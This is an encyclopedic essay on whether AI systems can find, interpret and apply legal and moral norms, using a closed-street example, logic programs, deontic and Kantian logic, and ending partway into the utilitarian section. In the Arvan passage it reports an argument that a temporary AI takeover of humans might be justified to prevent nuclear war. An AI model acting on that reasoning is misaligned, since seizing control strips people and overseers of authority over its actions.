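# Regulatory AI systems: whether a machine can apply legal and moral norms

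## What a regulatory AI system is and the steps it must carry out

A regulatory AI system is an automated system that finds the legal and moral norms relevant to a particular situation, interprets them and decides what they require. A norm is a statement of what someone must, may or must not do. Norms can be legal (drivers must stop at a red light) or moral (people must help a stranger in danger if they can do so with little risk or effort). Examples of regulatory AI systems would include a program that ruled on parking appeals and a self-driving car that worked out for itself whether it may cross a solid white line to let an ambulance through. People have speculated about automating the law since at least the 1940s. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a machine could apply norms properly, partly because they disagree about what applying them properly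 means.

Regulatory AI systems use AI to regulate. They are easy to confuse with laws that regulate AI by telling companies how they may build, sell and use it. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) writes that AI "changes sides" when it becomes a technique of regulation. Günther compares AI with the steam engine. Legislators in the nineteenth century made norms about who pays when a railway causes damage, but no steam engine could regulate the use of steam engines, whereas AI could regulate the use of AI and of much else.

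A tool that only retrieves legal texts, such as the ten closest cases, also falls outside the definition because it leaves the lawyer to apply the norm. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl distinguished a "documentary machine", which would find the relevant precedents, from a "consultation machine", which would answer the legal question. American law firms were commonly using the documentary kind by the late 1970s. The consultation kind took much longer to arrive, and commercial products are now moving from the first kind to the second. McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* describes research services that used to return documents and now answer questions, in one case with a finished memo. A service applies a norm when it answers a question such as "may my client evict this tenant?"

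A device that only makes a violation impossible is not a regulatory AI system. A speed bump enforces a speed limit, but it slows an ambulance as much as a joyrider. A module can hold a car to the limit whatever the driver does without determining whether the limit applies at the time. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction: an agent that cannot run a red light because an external mechanism blocks it has not shown that it recognises the prohibition.

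### Other names, and Solum's three capacities

These systems have no settled name. "Computational law" covers the automation of legal reasoning in general, though most work under that name concerns compliance, including with contracts and company travel policies. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) uses "automatically processable regulation" for regulation that someone has deliberately put into a form a computer can process. The term covers benefits calculators and manufacturing robots tied to safety standards, but also tools that only summarise legal documents and don't apply them. For courts, *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) uses "AI adjudication", and the lawyer Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran use "Judge AI" as the title of their 2026 paper. Both names are too narrow because they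 leave out systems that work outside courts, such as self-driving cars.

The most careful definition belongs to yet another name, "artificially intelligent law". Solum (2019), in *Artificially Intelligent Law*, reserves it for a deep-learning system (one built on neural networks that adjust themselves to data) with three capacities:

1. It can generate legal norms.
2. It can apply the legal norms that it generates.
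3. It can modify those norms in response to information about their effects.

Solum, a legal theorist, illustrates the definition with an invented intersection in a future Shanghai, where ten major roads, three highways, six light-rail lines and twenty-three pedestrian walkways meet. Signs and fines have failed there. Every driver would gain if all obeyed the rules, but none can trust the others to, and the resulting jams cost about 1.6 trillion yuan a year. So the city builds the Shanghai Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority (SAITA). SAITA writes the traffic code, informs drivers of it, detects violations by electronic surveillance, imposes fines and lifts offending cars off the road with cranes. It also experiments by introducing random variations and measuring their effect on traffic. After a while, the fine is 2,000 yuan for running a plain stop sign, 5,000 for a flashing one, and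 10,000 for one that flashes, spins and changes colour. When SAITA detects a new kind of harmful driving, it can invent a word for it and add a provision to the code. The first days go badly, but traffic is flowing within two years.

Solum contrasts SAITA with older expert systems such as DissoMaster, a program that calculated financial awards in divorces. DissoMaster ran a user's inputs through a fixed formula. It could not write or improve the formula.

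In 2019 Solum called artificially intelligent laws science fiction. Governments have since begun to use AI for parts of generating and modifying legal norms. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with AI. A UAE Cabinet press release from the same month, *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), described a "Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem" being developed there to produce legislation faster. Under the Emirati plan, at least, people still make the final decisions.

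A regulatory AI system needs only the middle capacity in Solum's list, applying norms, which is the main subject here. Its task is harder than SAITA's in one respect, because it has to apply norms that people wrote for other people, using words like "reasonable", "suitable" and "emergency". SAITA enforces its own code and can word every provision to suit its cameras.

### Rules, standards and principles

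Lawyers sort norms by how much they leave open. A rule such as "no vehicles" or "30 miles per hour" fixes its conditions in advance, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" leaves them to judgement.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives a clear example of the difference between a rule and a standard. Two friends have a car accident away from home, one is badly hurt, and a court must decide which state's law governs the damages. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which requires knowing only the location. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in this example points to the state where both friends live. The court has put the injured friend's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does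 not cap them, so the choice of law determines whether the friend can recover the full amount.

Rules seem well suited to machines, and for a long time machines could apply nothing else. Guitton and colleagues give the example of overtaking, which many traffic codes permit only where there is "a suitable gap" ahead, without specifying a distance. A programmer who wants a car to overtake has to supply a distance, adjusted for speed, acceleration and weather. This turns the standard into a rule, and programmers sometimes don't notice that they are interpreting the law. A large language model can take the phrase as written because it works on ordinary text. But the car must still pull out or stay put, so a threshold still has to be set, at the moment of decision instead of in the program.

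Some legal scholars expect the distinction to disappear. Günther discusses the "microdirective", a proposal that Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made in 2017. The legislature would state only a goal, such as safe traffic, and a machine would turn it into a command for each person at each moment. Their example is a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The driver receives a very precise rule, but the machine computed it from a very loose standard, so setting the limit still requires judgement, which the driver cannot see.

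Principles are looser still. A principle such as "no one should profit from their own wrong" counts in favour of a decision without settling it, and a weightier principle can outweigh it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin disagreed about the place of principles in law. Hart thought that when the rules don't settle a case, judges have discretion and in effect make new law. Dworkin thought that judges in such cases still work from principles already present in the law. A machine deciding such a case would be looking for an answer in existing law if Dworkin is right, but making a choice if Hart is right, which raises the question of who gave it the authority to choose.

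The first difference between legal and moral norms is where they come from. A legal system contains norms about making norms, which Hart called secondary rules and Hans Kelsen called authorising norms. Someone who doubts that a parking ban is law can trace it to a council, and the council's power to a statute. Nobody can trace the duty to help a dying stranger this way. It has no official text, and there is no highest court to settle disagreements about its limits. Legal and moral norms still mix, because the law itself uses words like "fair" and "reasonable". In *Law Without Mind*, Davis finds it easy to conceive of computers interpreting law in the sense of describing or predicting it, but much harder to conceive of them making moral judgements. If Davis is right, a system confined to law would still face this harder task whenever a statute contained one of those words.

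### The street case and the six steps

Suppose a town puts up a sign closing a street to all but emergency vehicles. A private car drives in, carrying a doctor to someone having a heart attack. In the opposite case, an ambulance drives in, but its driver is on the way to visit a friend.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, use almost the same pair of cases to show that a simple sign can communicate more than its literal meaning. They suggest that the car with medical staff might be allowed to enter, and the emergency vehicle on a social call might not. They explain this by saying that people treat a short rule as a quick substitute for what everyone affected would agree to if they had time to negotiate. One can doubt this explanation and still accept the examples. A system that compared vehicle types with the words on the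 sign would refuse the car with medical staff and admit the emergency vehicle on a social call.

To decide a case well, a system has to establish the facts, find the norms that apply, interpret them, settle conflicts and exceptions, give a decision with reasons, and respond if the decision is challenged. The steps are listed in this order for convenience. In practice a judge goes back and forth between facts and norms, because which facts matter depends on which norms apply, and a machine would have to do the same.

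Some facts are easy to establish. Cameras already read number plates and issue fines without a human looking. But a camera can't establish that the passenger is a doctor, that the heart attack is real or that the open road round the block would have taken six minutes longer. The system must ask someone and decide whether to believe the answer, and drivers facing a fine have a reason to lie. The ambulance case is harder, since nothing looks wrong from outside. Experiments on AI judges tend to skip this fact-finding step. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the model receives another judge's findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every source the parties cite.

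Machines are probably best at finding the legal norms. Besides the sign, the written law may include a by-law behind it, exemptions in the national traffic code and a general defence of necessity. Posner and Saran's literature review includes studies in which language models retrieved the relevant precedents from a database and selected the applicable statutory provisions. The moral norm in the case, that one should help a person who may be dying, is not on the sign, and a system that searched only the traffic code would not find it.

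The system must interpret "emergency vehicle", which may mean a type of vehicle, with a siren and the right registration, or any vehicle on its way to an emergency. Under the first reading only the ambulance may enter, and under the second only the car may. Hart called this feature of general words open texture, meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but leave unforeseen ones unsettled. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it is hard to get people to interpret natural-language rules consistently even in routine work, and suggests that AI agents may find it harder. An early sign of this difficulty comes from a 2025 study, included in Posner and Saran's review, that repeatedly gave the same legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some of these models, now several generations old, gave inconsistent answers to up to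 half of the questions.

If the system settles on the first reading, the doctor's car has broken the rule, and the system must then decide whether anything overrides that rule. A rule that holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it is called defeasible, and most traffic rules are of this kind. This step is easy when the law ranks the norms. In *Normative active inference* (2025), for example, a self-driving car must either respect a solid line or give way to an emergency vehicle, and a traffic code can specify in advance which comes first. The step is hard when nobody wrote the exception down. Levine and colleagues imagine a New Year's Eve party in a town with a 10 p.m. noise ordinance. The hosts have invited all the affected neighbours, who all consent to the late noise, but the ordinance has no clause for that. An officer who knew only about the noise would reasonably enforce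 the ordinance, while a system that knew about the consent and the ordinance's purpose would have grounds not to.

The system decides whether to impose a fine and gives reasons for its decision. Because a language model can write fluent reasons for either outcome, it is hard to know whether the written reasons played any part in the decision.

Then the driver objects. If the driver offers a new fact, such as the log of the emergency call, the system can reopen the case and run it again. An objection to how the system read the sign, or to the closure of the street, is harder to handle because the system must treat its earlier interpretation as possibly wrong. When fines are small, drivers may never object. Solum observes that contesting a camera's ticket usually costs more than it is worth, so the automated decision is close to final in practice.

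Existing tests cover these steps unevenly. *Judge AI* describes LegalBench, a collection of 162 tasks that sorts legal reasoning into its own six categories, including spotting the issue, recalling the rule and interpreting a text. These categories fall in the middle of the process and don't include getting the facts from an unwilling driver.

### Three questions about feasibility

Someone who asks whether a machine could decide the street case may be asking whether its decisions would match those of a good human decision-maker, whether it would understand the norm, or whether it would have the authority to apply it. The answers can differ. For example, a careless traffic warden has the authority to issue a fine but may have little understanding of the norm, while a retired judge who sees the same case may understand it perfectly but has no such authority.

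Researchers can measure only matching, and only if they know whom the machine should match. Lawyers disagree about that, because formalists want judges to decide by the legal materials alone, while realists hold that judges do, and perhaps should, let justice, policy or sympathy play a part. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as the earlier study of human judges did. They then concede that a judge who departs from the law may be using the discretion that a standard allows, or pursuing justice. A formalist could therefore call the machine that fines the doctor accurate even though a realist would call it a bad judge.

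McBride makes the sharpest claim about understanding, arguing that neither a correct answer nor an answer set out in steps is evidence of reasoning, because these systems generate text from statistical patterns. Some of the support for this is dated, such as earlier models' poor results on analogies. The core argument does not depend on scores, so no performance could count against it, which is both a strength and a difficulty. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) similarly argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would be undesirable as a judge, because its prediction would come from correlations among things like patterns of syntax. Solum instead considers only functional capacity. If a system does the work as well as the human institution it would replace, Solum sees no further objection in what it is made of.

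This disagreement matters in practice only where matching is incomplete. A system that lets the doctor through because the case resembles others in its training data may fail on the next unusual case, such as a vet on the way to a collapsed police horse, and its lack of understanding then leads to a wrong decision. If no such failure ever occurred, critics like Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to base their argument on the process alone.

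Authority does not follow from either of the others. DissoMaster had none, but negotiators and judges might still treat its figures as decisive. Solum notes that a legislature could also have given it authority by requiring divorce awards to conform to its output. The UAE Cabinet's position is that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", however much AI informs the decision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives a reason for keeping responsibility with humans: restricting or disconnecting a machine that has caused harm does not have the same effect as punishing a person. This argument concerns who should answer for a decision, so it would hold even if the machine made the decision better than a person would.

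### Four positions on whether a machine could do it

Rationalists and utilitarians make the main arguments that a machine could apply norms, while intuitionists and defenders of the embodied view make the main arguments that it could not.

Rationalists hold that people reach legal and moral judgements by reasoning from general principles. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of reasoning as deliberate and mostly slow. If rationalists are right, a machine that can reason can carry out the steps of interpreting a norm and deriving a decision from it.

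Utilitarians hold that the right act or rule is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. When norms conflict or an exception might apply, the machine can use this view to calculate whether the minutes saved for the patient outweigh the danger to the people the closure protects.

Intuitionists in psychology hold that people make moral judgements first, typically as quick emotional reactions, and come up with reasons afterwards. Intuitionists in ethics hold that people know some moral truths without inferring them from anything. Both views bear on how exceptions are recognized, because a machine with only written norms and a method of inference might never detect that the doctor's case calls for one.

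On the embodied view, understanding and judgement depend on having a living body and taking part in a shared way of life, so a machine already has trouble establishing the facts and interpreting the norm, before any reasoning or calculation begins. Van Grunsven (2026) applies this view to the courts in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. The paper draws on enactivism, a theory that treats perception as something a living creature does, to argue that AI adjudication would disrupt the law's ability to improve people's moral perception.

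## Deriving decisions from written norms and the rationalist case

The rationalist argument that a machine could apply norms treats a decision as a conclusion that follows logically from norms and facts. It has three premises:

1. Norms are general. A ban on private vehicles covers every private vehicle, including models that nobody has designed yet.
2. Applying a norm to a case is inference. If anyone who takes a private vehicle into the street must pay a fine, and this driver has taken one in, then this driver must pay a fine.
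3. Machines can carry out inference.

If all three are true, a machine with the right norms and the right facts can reach the right decision. Hardly anyone disputes that machines can carry out inference, because programs have been proving theorems since the 1950s. But the example about the fine works so neatly because someone has already classified the car as private and decided that no exemption applies. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people can write down in advance everything the inference will need. Rationalists often leave this premise unstated, and it is the one critics mostly attack.

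### From Leibniz to the British Nationality Act

Gottfried Leibniz, a seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician who trained as a lawyer, hoped for a symbolic language so exact that people who disagreed could calculate who was right. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed a more modest use of logic, in which drafters would put rules into logical form to find ambiguities and test the consequences before the rules took effect.

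Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a real statute. The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen, and they wrote it in Prolog, a programming language in which each rule consists of a conclusion and its conditions. Simplified, their rule for the Act's opening subsection is that x is a British citizen if:

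- x was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth came on or after the day the Act took effect, and
- x then had a parent who was a citizen or had settled in the country.

Prolog works backwards from a question to the conditions that would answer it. In one session, the user asked whether a child called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompted for Peter's date and place of birth and his father's name, then for similar details about the father. It confirmed that Peter was a citizen and, on request, printed the rules that led to the answer.

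The group worked by trial and error. They had to rewrite their first rules when they found that a later subsection depended on how a person had become a citizen. Then they found that a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and that a child could become legitimate when the parents married, so they had to change "parent of" to "parent of, on a given date" everywhere. They point out that nobody can prove such a translation correct, because there is no more basic specification to check it against.

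Supporters of fully computable law can build on this design. Where citizenship depended on the Immigration Act 1971, the program needed an outside answer, which Sergot and colleagues note could come from a human expert or a second program encoding that Act. They also imagine payroll software built directly from tax and sick-pay legislation. If every statute had a program and each program could call the others, a machine could in principle trace any question of statute law down to its most basic terms. With the microdirectives that Günther discusses, a machine would go further and compute a separate command for each driver.

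The Nationality Act leaves some of those basic terms undefined, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse." The program assumed that such phrases applied and attached them to its answer as conditions, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This makes the assumption explicit, but it doesn't help the official who has to assess Peter's character. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. They had picked an Act that was largely self-contained and that, in 1983, no court had yet complicated. Their program is good evidence that a machine can compute the consequences of a statute once someone has settled its terms, but weak evidence that a machine can settle the terms as well.

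### Duties, permissions and a paradox

The nationality program worked out people's status. A closed street involves duties, which have a logic of their own, deontic logic. It starts from a single operator, O, meaning "it is obligatory that". If e stands for "the car enters the street" and ¬ for "not", then:

- Oe means that the car must enter (obligation).
- O¬e means that the car must not enter (prohibition).
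- ¬O¬e means that the car may enter (permission), because nothing obliges it to stay out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and finds it quite explicitly in Leibniz. The standard modern system adds rules for reasoning with O. One is that if p ought to be the case, and it ought to be that p implies q, then q ought to be the case. Another is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The system has no rule that what is obligatory happens, because people violate their obligations.

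Breaches still cause trouble for the standard system, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the problem with a broken promise and the apology that ought to follow. A fine for entering the street has the same structure. Let f stand for "the driver pays the fine":

1. O¬e. The car ought to stay out.
2. O(¬e → ¬f). It ought to be that if the car stays out, the driver pays no fine.
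3. e → Of. If the car enters, the driver ought to pay the fine.
4. e. The car enters.

These four statements seem consistent, and any traffic authority would accept them all. But lines 1 and 2 give O¬f, so the driver ought not to pay, while lines 3 and 4 give Of, so the driver ought to pay. The system rules out such conflicts, so this is a contradiction. Dropping the rule against conflicts makes matters worse, because in systems of this kind a single conflict implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. One can also still derive that the driver ought to stay out and pay the fine for entering.

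This happens because logicians define O using the possible worlds that are acceptable by the standards of ours. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of those worlds. The car stays out in every one of them, so nobody there owes a fine for entering. The system therefore cannot describe the best course once someone has done wrong, and enforcement deals largely with such cases.

Logicians have proposed many repairs. José Carmo and Andrew Jones separate ideal obligations (stay out and pay nothing) from actual ones (pay, now that you have entered). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the two duties apply at different times. Timing probably resolves the street case, since the duty to stay out applies until the car enters and the duty to pay applies from then on. A programmer can attach times to duties much as the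 nationality program attached dates to parenthood. The paradox therefore counts against one system of logic, which rationalists can abandon while keeping their argument.

### Encoding the street case

The street sign can become a short program:

1. Anyone who drives a vehicle into the street must pay the fine.
2. Anyone who drives an emergency vehicle into the street need not pay the fine.
3. Line 2 overrides line 1.
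4. A vehicle is an emergency vehicle if its registration lists it as an ambulance, fire engine or police car.
5. Fact: the driver took this car into the street.
6. Fact: the registration lists this car as private.

Lines 1 and 2 are defeasible rules. The conclusion of a defeasible rule stands if the facts meet its conditions and a stronger rule overrides any applicable rule against it. In the doctor's case, the facts meet the conditions of line 1. Nothing shows that the car is an emergency vehicle, so line 2 does not apply and the driver pays. When an ambulance driver goes to visit a friend, the ambulance still counts as an emergency vehicle under line 4, so line 2 overrides line 1 and the driver pays nothing. The program has followed its text exactly, but most people would say it got both cases wrong.

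The street program gets from "nothing shows that this is an emergency vehicle" to "it is not one" by what programmers call negation as failure, which treats a claim as false when every attempt to prove it fails. Sergot and colleagues found that this suited most exceptions in the Nationality Act, since it is natural to assume that people are not exceptions until someone shows that they are. Abandoned babies were a problem because the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Under negation as failure alone, a baby with unknown parents would not have become a citizen, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. Whoever encodes a norm therefore also decides who is disadvantaged when evidence is missing, which in the street program is the driver.

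Conclusions that rest on missing evidence can change. If the baby's parents turned up and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion, a possibility for which the Act had no provision. A fine could disappear in the same way when the driver produced the log of the emergency call, but only if some line made the call relevant. The town has to add one:

7. Anyone who drives a doctor to a patient need not pay the fine.
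8. Line 7 overrides line 1.

The doctor's driver is now exempt, but so is someone driving a doctor to a routine blood-pressure check, while a neighbour who drives a defibrillator to the same heart attack still has to pay. Suppose the town rewrites line 7 to cover anyone bringing medical help to a person whose life is in danger, when no open road is fast enough. That fixes both cases, but a panic attack can look like a heart attack, so the line should also cover a driver who reasonably believed that a life was in danger. "Reasonably" is a standard, so the program now depends on the same kind of phrase as "good character". Line 2 also needs an exception for ambulances on social calls, and that exception needs its own exception for a crew that is visiting a friend but still on call.

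Lawyers have general principles for ranking rules: a higher source beats a lower one, a specific rule beats a general one, and a later rule beats an earlier one. A programmer can encode these, so that a national exemption for medical emergencies would override the town's by-law. But the principles can conflict, for instance when an older specific rule contradicts a newer general one, and, more importantly, they only rank rules that exist.

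A rationalist can fairly reply that legislatures and courts also build up exceptions one awkward case at a time, and that a program keeps every exception once someone has added it. This is a good argument for maintaining such programs, but the town learns that an exception is missing only after the program has fined someone it should not have.

### Deriving the exception from a principle

A rationalist can try to derive exceptions, rather than list them, from a principle general enough to cover cases nobody foresaw. Immanuel Kant's best-known candidate is that people should act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they could will everyone to follow.

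Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, express a version of this in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. They distrust machines that learn ethics purely from human behaviour, because how people behave does not settle how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. In their design the principles come from moral philosophy, and machine learning only helps to establish facts. The machine evaluates an action plan, meaning an action together with the agent's reasons for it, with three tests:

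- **Universalisation:** the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way and the reasons would still hold.
- **Utility:** the agent can rationally believe that the plan produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.
- **Autonomy:** the agent is not forced to believe that the plan is incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

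If C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action, the universalisation test is:

◇ₐ P [ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ]

The part in square brackets describes a situation in which every agent x treats reasons C as justifying action A, while agent a has those reasons and does A. P means that the situation is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. Someone who steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and nobody would get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner probably fails too, because other drivers would stop giving way if all ambulances did the same.

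The same test applies to the doctor's case. The driver plans to drive into the closed street because the car is carrying medical help to someone who may die and the street is the quickest way. If everyone with those reasons drove in, the street would see a few extra cars a year and would still be the quickest way, so the plan passes. Another driver plans to drive in because he is late for work and wants the quickest way. If every late driver did this, the street would fill up and stop being quick, so that plan fails. The test separates the two drivers without a special rule for doctors and would also give the right result for the neighbour with the defibrillator, which is a real success for the rationalist.

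The test handles the ambulance on a social call less well. A town has few ambulances, so the street would stay quick even if all their drivers cut through to see friends. The driver's plan therefore seems to pass the test, although the driver is abusing the exemption. One could answer that the town would tighten the exemption, just as the shop would guard its watches, but that is a guess about what the town council would do.

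The autonomy test also has a gap. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian dashing in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end collision might not happen, even if one is likely. If the possibility of avoiding harm is enough, a driver who raced down the closed street among pedestrians would also pass as long as hitting someone was not certain, and only the utility test would account for the risk.

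Even if the driver's action fully passes the test, this shows only that it was permissible by Kantian standards. The by-law still imposes a fine, and the system needs a legal norm, such as a defence of necessity, that treats moral permission as a legal excuse.

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) carries out a universalisation test as a full logical proof. Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it on a false promise to repay. The proof assumes that Karli wills a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, and also wills that her own false promise gets her the money there. Given some background facts about promises, her promise both would and would not be a means of getting the money. This contradiction makes the plan impermissible. Permissibility depends on an action together with its purpose, so the logic can permit a surgeon to cut a willing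 patient and forbid the same cut in a murder, without a listed exception for surgery.

The derivations depend heavily on the background facts. One is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. Taken literally, this means a single false promise anywhere would end all lending. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms like "few" and "most". The street case also needs these terms, because ten extra cars a year and ten thousand have very different effects.

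In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that machines can apply Kant's test even though they lack free will and autonomy in Kant's sense. A Kantian might object that a machine cannot follow Kant at all, because for Kant an action has moral worth only when a free agent does it out of respect for the moral law. But a child who tells the truth because a parent insists on it does the right thing without yet being a moral agent. Designers can likewise constrain a machine by moral principles without holding it morally accountable. Sanwoolu's view seems right for a regulatory AI system, since a driver contesting a fine wants the correct result, and it makes little difference whether the machine applied the test out of respect for the moral law.

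The source of the maxims is a more serious problem. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that causing someone pain is wrong unless it is a lawful punishment, but that the punishment is also wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. A universalisation test can be applied to any maxim, but someone has to notice that the wrongful conviction matters and include it in the maxim. Olson assumes that the maxims are already available, and warns that a true but badly chosen description can change the verdict. For example, murder might be permitted if it were described as "destroying a collection of cells". Olson also excludes surrounding circumstances from maxims, since people could tailor the maxims to get the verdict they want. In the street case, this would leave out the fact that no open road was fast enough.

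Sanwoolu replies that people form maxims through practical judgement and that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, have a working equivalent of this judgement. A transformer weighs each word against the words around it, so it can distinguish the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down". This shows sensitivity to linguistic context, but noticing which facts matter morally requires much more.

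Sanwoolu also tested this on Google's Gemini in 2024, using the case of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first offered a maxim about wasting energy and concluded that it failed. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, it offered three. A maxim of using whatever appliances are available probably failed. A maxim of using this oven because Harry could not afford a better one might pass or fail, and a maxim of using it just once, while working towards something more sustainable, probably passed. Sanwoolu takes the alternatives as a sign of sensitivity to context, but concedes that Gemini argued from consequences more than a Kantian should. Current models would probably argue better. But the verdict on the same act changed with the maxim, and a better model would also be better at finding a maxim to suit whichever verdict someone wanted.

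### Open texture

Hart's argument about open texture, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), goes against the premise that people can write everything down in advance. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The town wanted a quiet, safe street and never weighed that aim against the life of someone at the far end. When the doctor's car arrives, somebody has to choose between the two. Nobody can infer that choice from the sign, because the necessary premise does not exist yet.

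If Dworkin is right that existing principles settle such cases, the machine has premises to infer from, but someone still has to state those principles and their weights.

Rationalists more commonly reply by conceding that some cases are unclear but pointing out that most are clear, so a machine should decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. The conditional answers of the nationality program already worked somewhat like this, and Sergot and colleagues suggest adding rules of thumb based on earlier decisions. But the machine then has to recognise which cases are unclear. Line 4 of the street program defines emergency vehicles by their registration, so the program treats the doctor's car like any other private car and fines the driver without flagging the case as unclear. When the programmer replaced the vague term with a precise definition, the program lost the indication that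 the case needed judgement.

A language model could read the sign and flag the doctor's car as doubtful. Experiments with ambiguous rules can measure how reliably models flag such cases. But such a model relies on what it has learned about how people use words, so its success would support a different argument from the argument that decisions can be derived from written norms.

### Following a rule

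Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a deeper objection. A teacher trains a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit this odd understanding of the instruction as well as the teacher's. Explaining the instruction in other words may not help, since the pupil can take those words in an odd way too. If every rule needed another rule to interpret it, nobody could apply any rule.

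A by-law could define an emergency vehicle as one "used for emergency purposes", but someone would still have to decide whether the private car is being used for those purposes today. Another definition could settle that, but its words would need interpreting too. The nationality program replaced each defined term with simpler ones until it reached terms with no definition, then asked a person whether those applied. Wittgenstein thought that training and shared practice end such chains of definitions. People who have learned to follow signs mostly follow them without interpreting them, in ways that others recognise as correct.

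Rationalists have two replies. The first is that human judges face the same problem as machines, and they manage. This is true, though critics can answer that judges manage because they belong to the practice. The second is that a program does not have to interpret its rules, because the processor just executes them. The philosopher Saul Kripke answered in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein that execution determines what a machine does but not what it should do. A processor executes a faulty line in the same way as a correct one. To call line 4 a mistake, someone has to compare its results with what people in the town would count as obeying the sign.

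The rationalist can accept that correctness comes from human practice and claim only that a machine can conform to it. This narrower claim is easy to defend for ordinary parking fines, where the practice is settled, but harder to defend for the doctor's car, because the town may not yet have a practice for the machine to match.

### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that anyone who gives a machine moral principles must choose how strictly to define the words in those principles, and that every option has bad results.

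If the designers fix the meanings strictly, they might interpret Kant's demand to treat people as ends in themselves as a ban on ever initiating physical force. The machine then could not drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding an exception for bridges would not solve the problem, because people do not agree on a list of exceptions to any moral rule.

Giving the machine freedom to interpret creates a different problem, which Arvan illustrates with the film *I, Robot*. In the film, a computer ordered not to let humans come to harm concludes that it must enslave people to protect them. Designers could forbid that interpretation, but they would then be fixing meanings strictly again. Arvan thinks they might also regret forbidding it, because a temporary takeover might be justified if it were the only way to stop a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

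The remaining option is to let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour. Arvan expects such a machine to pick up human failings, including theft and murder, and to magnify them because of its greater abilities.

All three problems appear in the street case. A strict definition of "emergency vehicle" would get the doctor's driver fined. A loose one would let any hurried driver claim an emergency. A definition learned from traffic wardens' past decisions would include whatever favouritism those wardens showed. Arvan proposes that machines copy the way people cope, which is to imagine different pasts and futures and keep renegotiating with one another what moral words mean. Arvan thinks machines might eventually do this better than people.

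The rationalist's best reply is that legal systems face the same choice and combine strict rules where drivers need to know exactly what is allowed, looser words where cases vary, and courts to settle disputes about meaning. Arvan's case against strict meanings relies heavily on people's disagreement about them. In law, a court can impose a binding interpretation despite disagreement, and a strict rule that is slightly wrong may still be worth having if it is predictable.

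This reply works for the by-law but not for the duty to help someone who may be dying, since no court has the final word on what that duty requires. A programmer who decides how much danger to pedestrians that duty can justify makes the choice for the whole town without anyone's authority.

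## Weighing consequences and the utilitarian case

Utilitarians think a programmer can calculate how much danger to pedestrians the duty to help would justify. They judge decisions by their total consequences, so for them applying a norm means estimating the results of each option, putting a value on those results and adding them up. A machine might do this better than a traffic warden or a judge, because computers add faster than people and have no personal ties to the drivers.

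The usual formula gives the expected utility of an action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o of an action a. P(o | a) is the probability of o if someone does a, and U(o), the utility of o, measures how good o would be for everyone taken together. The best action is the one with the highest total.

Act utilitarians apply the formula to one act at a time, so an act-utilitarian system would calculate whether this car should enter the closed street today. Rule utilitarians look for the rule that would do the most good if people generally followed it, and then judge each act by that rule. A rule-utilitarian system would first choose a rule about closed streets and then apply it to the car.

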